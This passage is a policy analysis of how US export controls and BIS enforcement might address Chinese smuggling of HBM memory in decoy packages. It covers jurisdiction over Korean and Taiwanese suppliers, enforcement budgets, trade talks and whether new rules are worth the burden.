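According to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), the bill was pending in the House in June 2026, and a New Jersey congressman had offered it as an amendment to a House Rules Committee print. It doesn't seem to have been included in the final defense bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) names three export-control bills in that text: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act.

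### Jurisdiction over Korean memory and Taiwanese packages

Most of the companies involved are outside the United States. BIS reaches them through foreign direct product rules, which apply US export law to goods made abroad with American technology or tools. Their effect on a decoy changes along the way:

1. A South Korean memory maker ships bare HBM3E to a packaging plant in Taiwan. It needs a US license only if it knows that the memory is for a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent.
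2. The plant ships the finished package to Hong Kong. If the package counts as HBM, the plant needs a license. If it counts as a weak processor, US law may not apply to the shipment at all, unless the package has enough American content or the plant knows that Huawei is involved.
3. Couriers take the package to Shenzhen, where BIS has almost no practical power.

The dominant-function test also matters at the second step, because the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips covers only items in certain control entries. Classifying a decoy as HBM would therefore give BIS jurisdiction over the shipment as well as a reason to refuse it.

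Even with legal jurisdiction, American agents need the local authorities' help or leverage over the company to search a plant in Taiwan. The United States has leverage over Samsung and SK Hynix because the Commerce Department decided in August 2025 to require licenses before either company installed American equipment in its Chinese factories (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Both companies presumably want to stay on good terms with the department that handles their applications.

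Washington can put only limited pressure on the two companies, because they supply more than 80% of the world's HBM by revenue and American accelerator makers can't buy as much as they need. A credible threat would have to be fairly small, such as delaying an equipment license.

South Korea could act more effectively under its own law. Its customs officers can inspect a shipment before it leaves, and its prosecutors can search a Korean design firm and trace payments. By mid-2024, the United States had already asked South Korea to adopt chip controls like its own, though the request mainly concerned manufacturing equipment. A narrower request covering HBM packaged with useless processors might be easier to accept, since Korean memory makers would lose very few legitimate sales.

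### What BIS has the means to enforce

AI Frontiers says BIS's enforcement is very short of resources and urges Congress to grant the agency the $303 million the president requested, a 60% increase. That implies a budget of about $190 million at the time for controls on everything from machine tools to software. At the Shenzhen price of $4,000 a stack, the 320,000 smuggled stacks in Epoch AI's speculative scenario would be worth $1.28 billion.

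The agency needs the same investigators for its work on whole servers. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases in which shell companies and false paperwork moved hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. A case about decoys would be harder, because the investigators would also have to show that the package was misclassified under a term nobody has defined.

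Unclear export rules have already caused problems. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters need a license to sell advanced AI chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips without a license, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap had existed. The meaning of "dominant function" has been unclear for more than 18 months.

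Because BIS has so few investigators, it should probably prefer measures that require others to do the checking. A packaging plant, for example, can calculate a ratio for every order it receives. Removal tests and a database of stacks would need staff that the agency doesn't have.

#### Trade talks

BIS also has to take negotiations with Beijing into account when writing any new rule. In November 2025 it began a one-year suspension of its Affiliates Rule, which had extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to the subsidiaries they control. AI Frontiers reports that a plan to put CXMT on the main blacklist also seems to have been shelved for diplomatic reasons. Beijing has been asking for looser controls on HBM, so a new memory threshold would conspicuously go against that request.

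Guidance on what the existing rule means would be easier to defend, because BIS could truthfully say it wasn't adding a control. Beijing might object anyway. In July 2026 it denounced the three bills in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Congress is less bound by the talks, though the White House still has influence there. The Business Times reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to strip the GAIN AI Act from that year's defense bill.

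### Is it worth the trouble?

A skeptic can point out that decoys account for a small part of the memory that reaches or could reach China, so it seems odd to pursue couriers carrying loose stacks while licensing much larger exports. In January 2026, John Moolenaar wrote to the Commerce Department on behalf of the House Select Committee on China (2026), citing reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s. He worried that these would use up HBM3E that American customers needed. Two million H200s contain 12 million stacks, nearly 40 times as many as in Epoch AI's scenario for smuggled memory.

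Restricted accelerators also reach China without a license. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) and *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) each cover an investigation of this trade. A Chinese company with money and patience can apparently get a complete Nvidia accelerator, which is better than a Huawei accelerator with recovered memory.

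Substitutes could also reduce demand for imported HBM. Huawei already sells the Ascend 950PR with slower memory, and Chinese HBM production is growing, though more slowly than forecasters expected. By the time BIS had drafted a rule, taken comments and trained inspectors, the price of a stack in Shenzhen might have fallen far enough to end the decoy trade without the rule.

These are good arguments against a burdensome rule, but they only slightly weaken the case for one that is easy to comply with. Memory is the bottleneck now. AI Frontiers expects the limited supply of domestic HBM to restrict how many advanced chips Huawei can make, and smuggled stacks directly ease that shortage. Using slower memory doesn't avoid the problem, because matching one 950DT with 950PRs, which use slower memory, takes two and a half times as many processor dies, and China is short of those as well.

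Selling H200s also conflicts less with the HBM controls than it seems to, because the memory in an H200 stays with Nvidia's processor and doesn't help Huawei's production. Part of the case for the sales is that Chinese companies with access to American chips won't want inferior domestic ones. Grunewald and Akula argue that this strategy needs strong HBM controls, since it works only while Huawei's accelerators remain scarce and inferior. People can support action on decoys whether they favor or oppose the H200 sales.

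The two sides disagree mostly about how long the shortage will last. If Chinese factories can supply Huawei by 2028, a stack registry or a program of removal tests would take effect just as the problem was fading. If Chinese yields stay poor, the registry seems worth setting up. In either case, red-flag guidance and a published ratio would help within months, and BIS could easily withdraw them later.

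A government that restricts the equipment for making HBM should expect more smuggling of the memory itself. AI Frontiers recommends controls on the equipment for hybrid bonding, which future HBM will probably need. The December 2024 package of US controls aimed to cut off 16 Chinese entities, including Huawei's memory supplier XMC, from foreign tools, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*. If those measures work, Chinese HBM will stay scarce and loose stacks will stay expensive, which gives smugglers more reason to build decoys.
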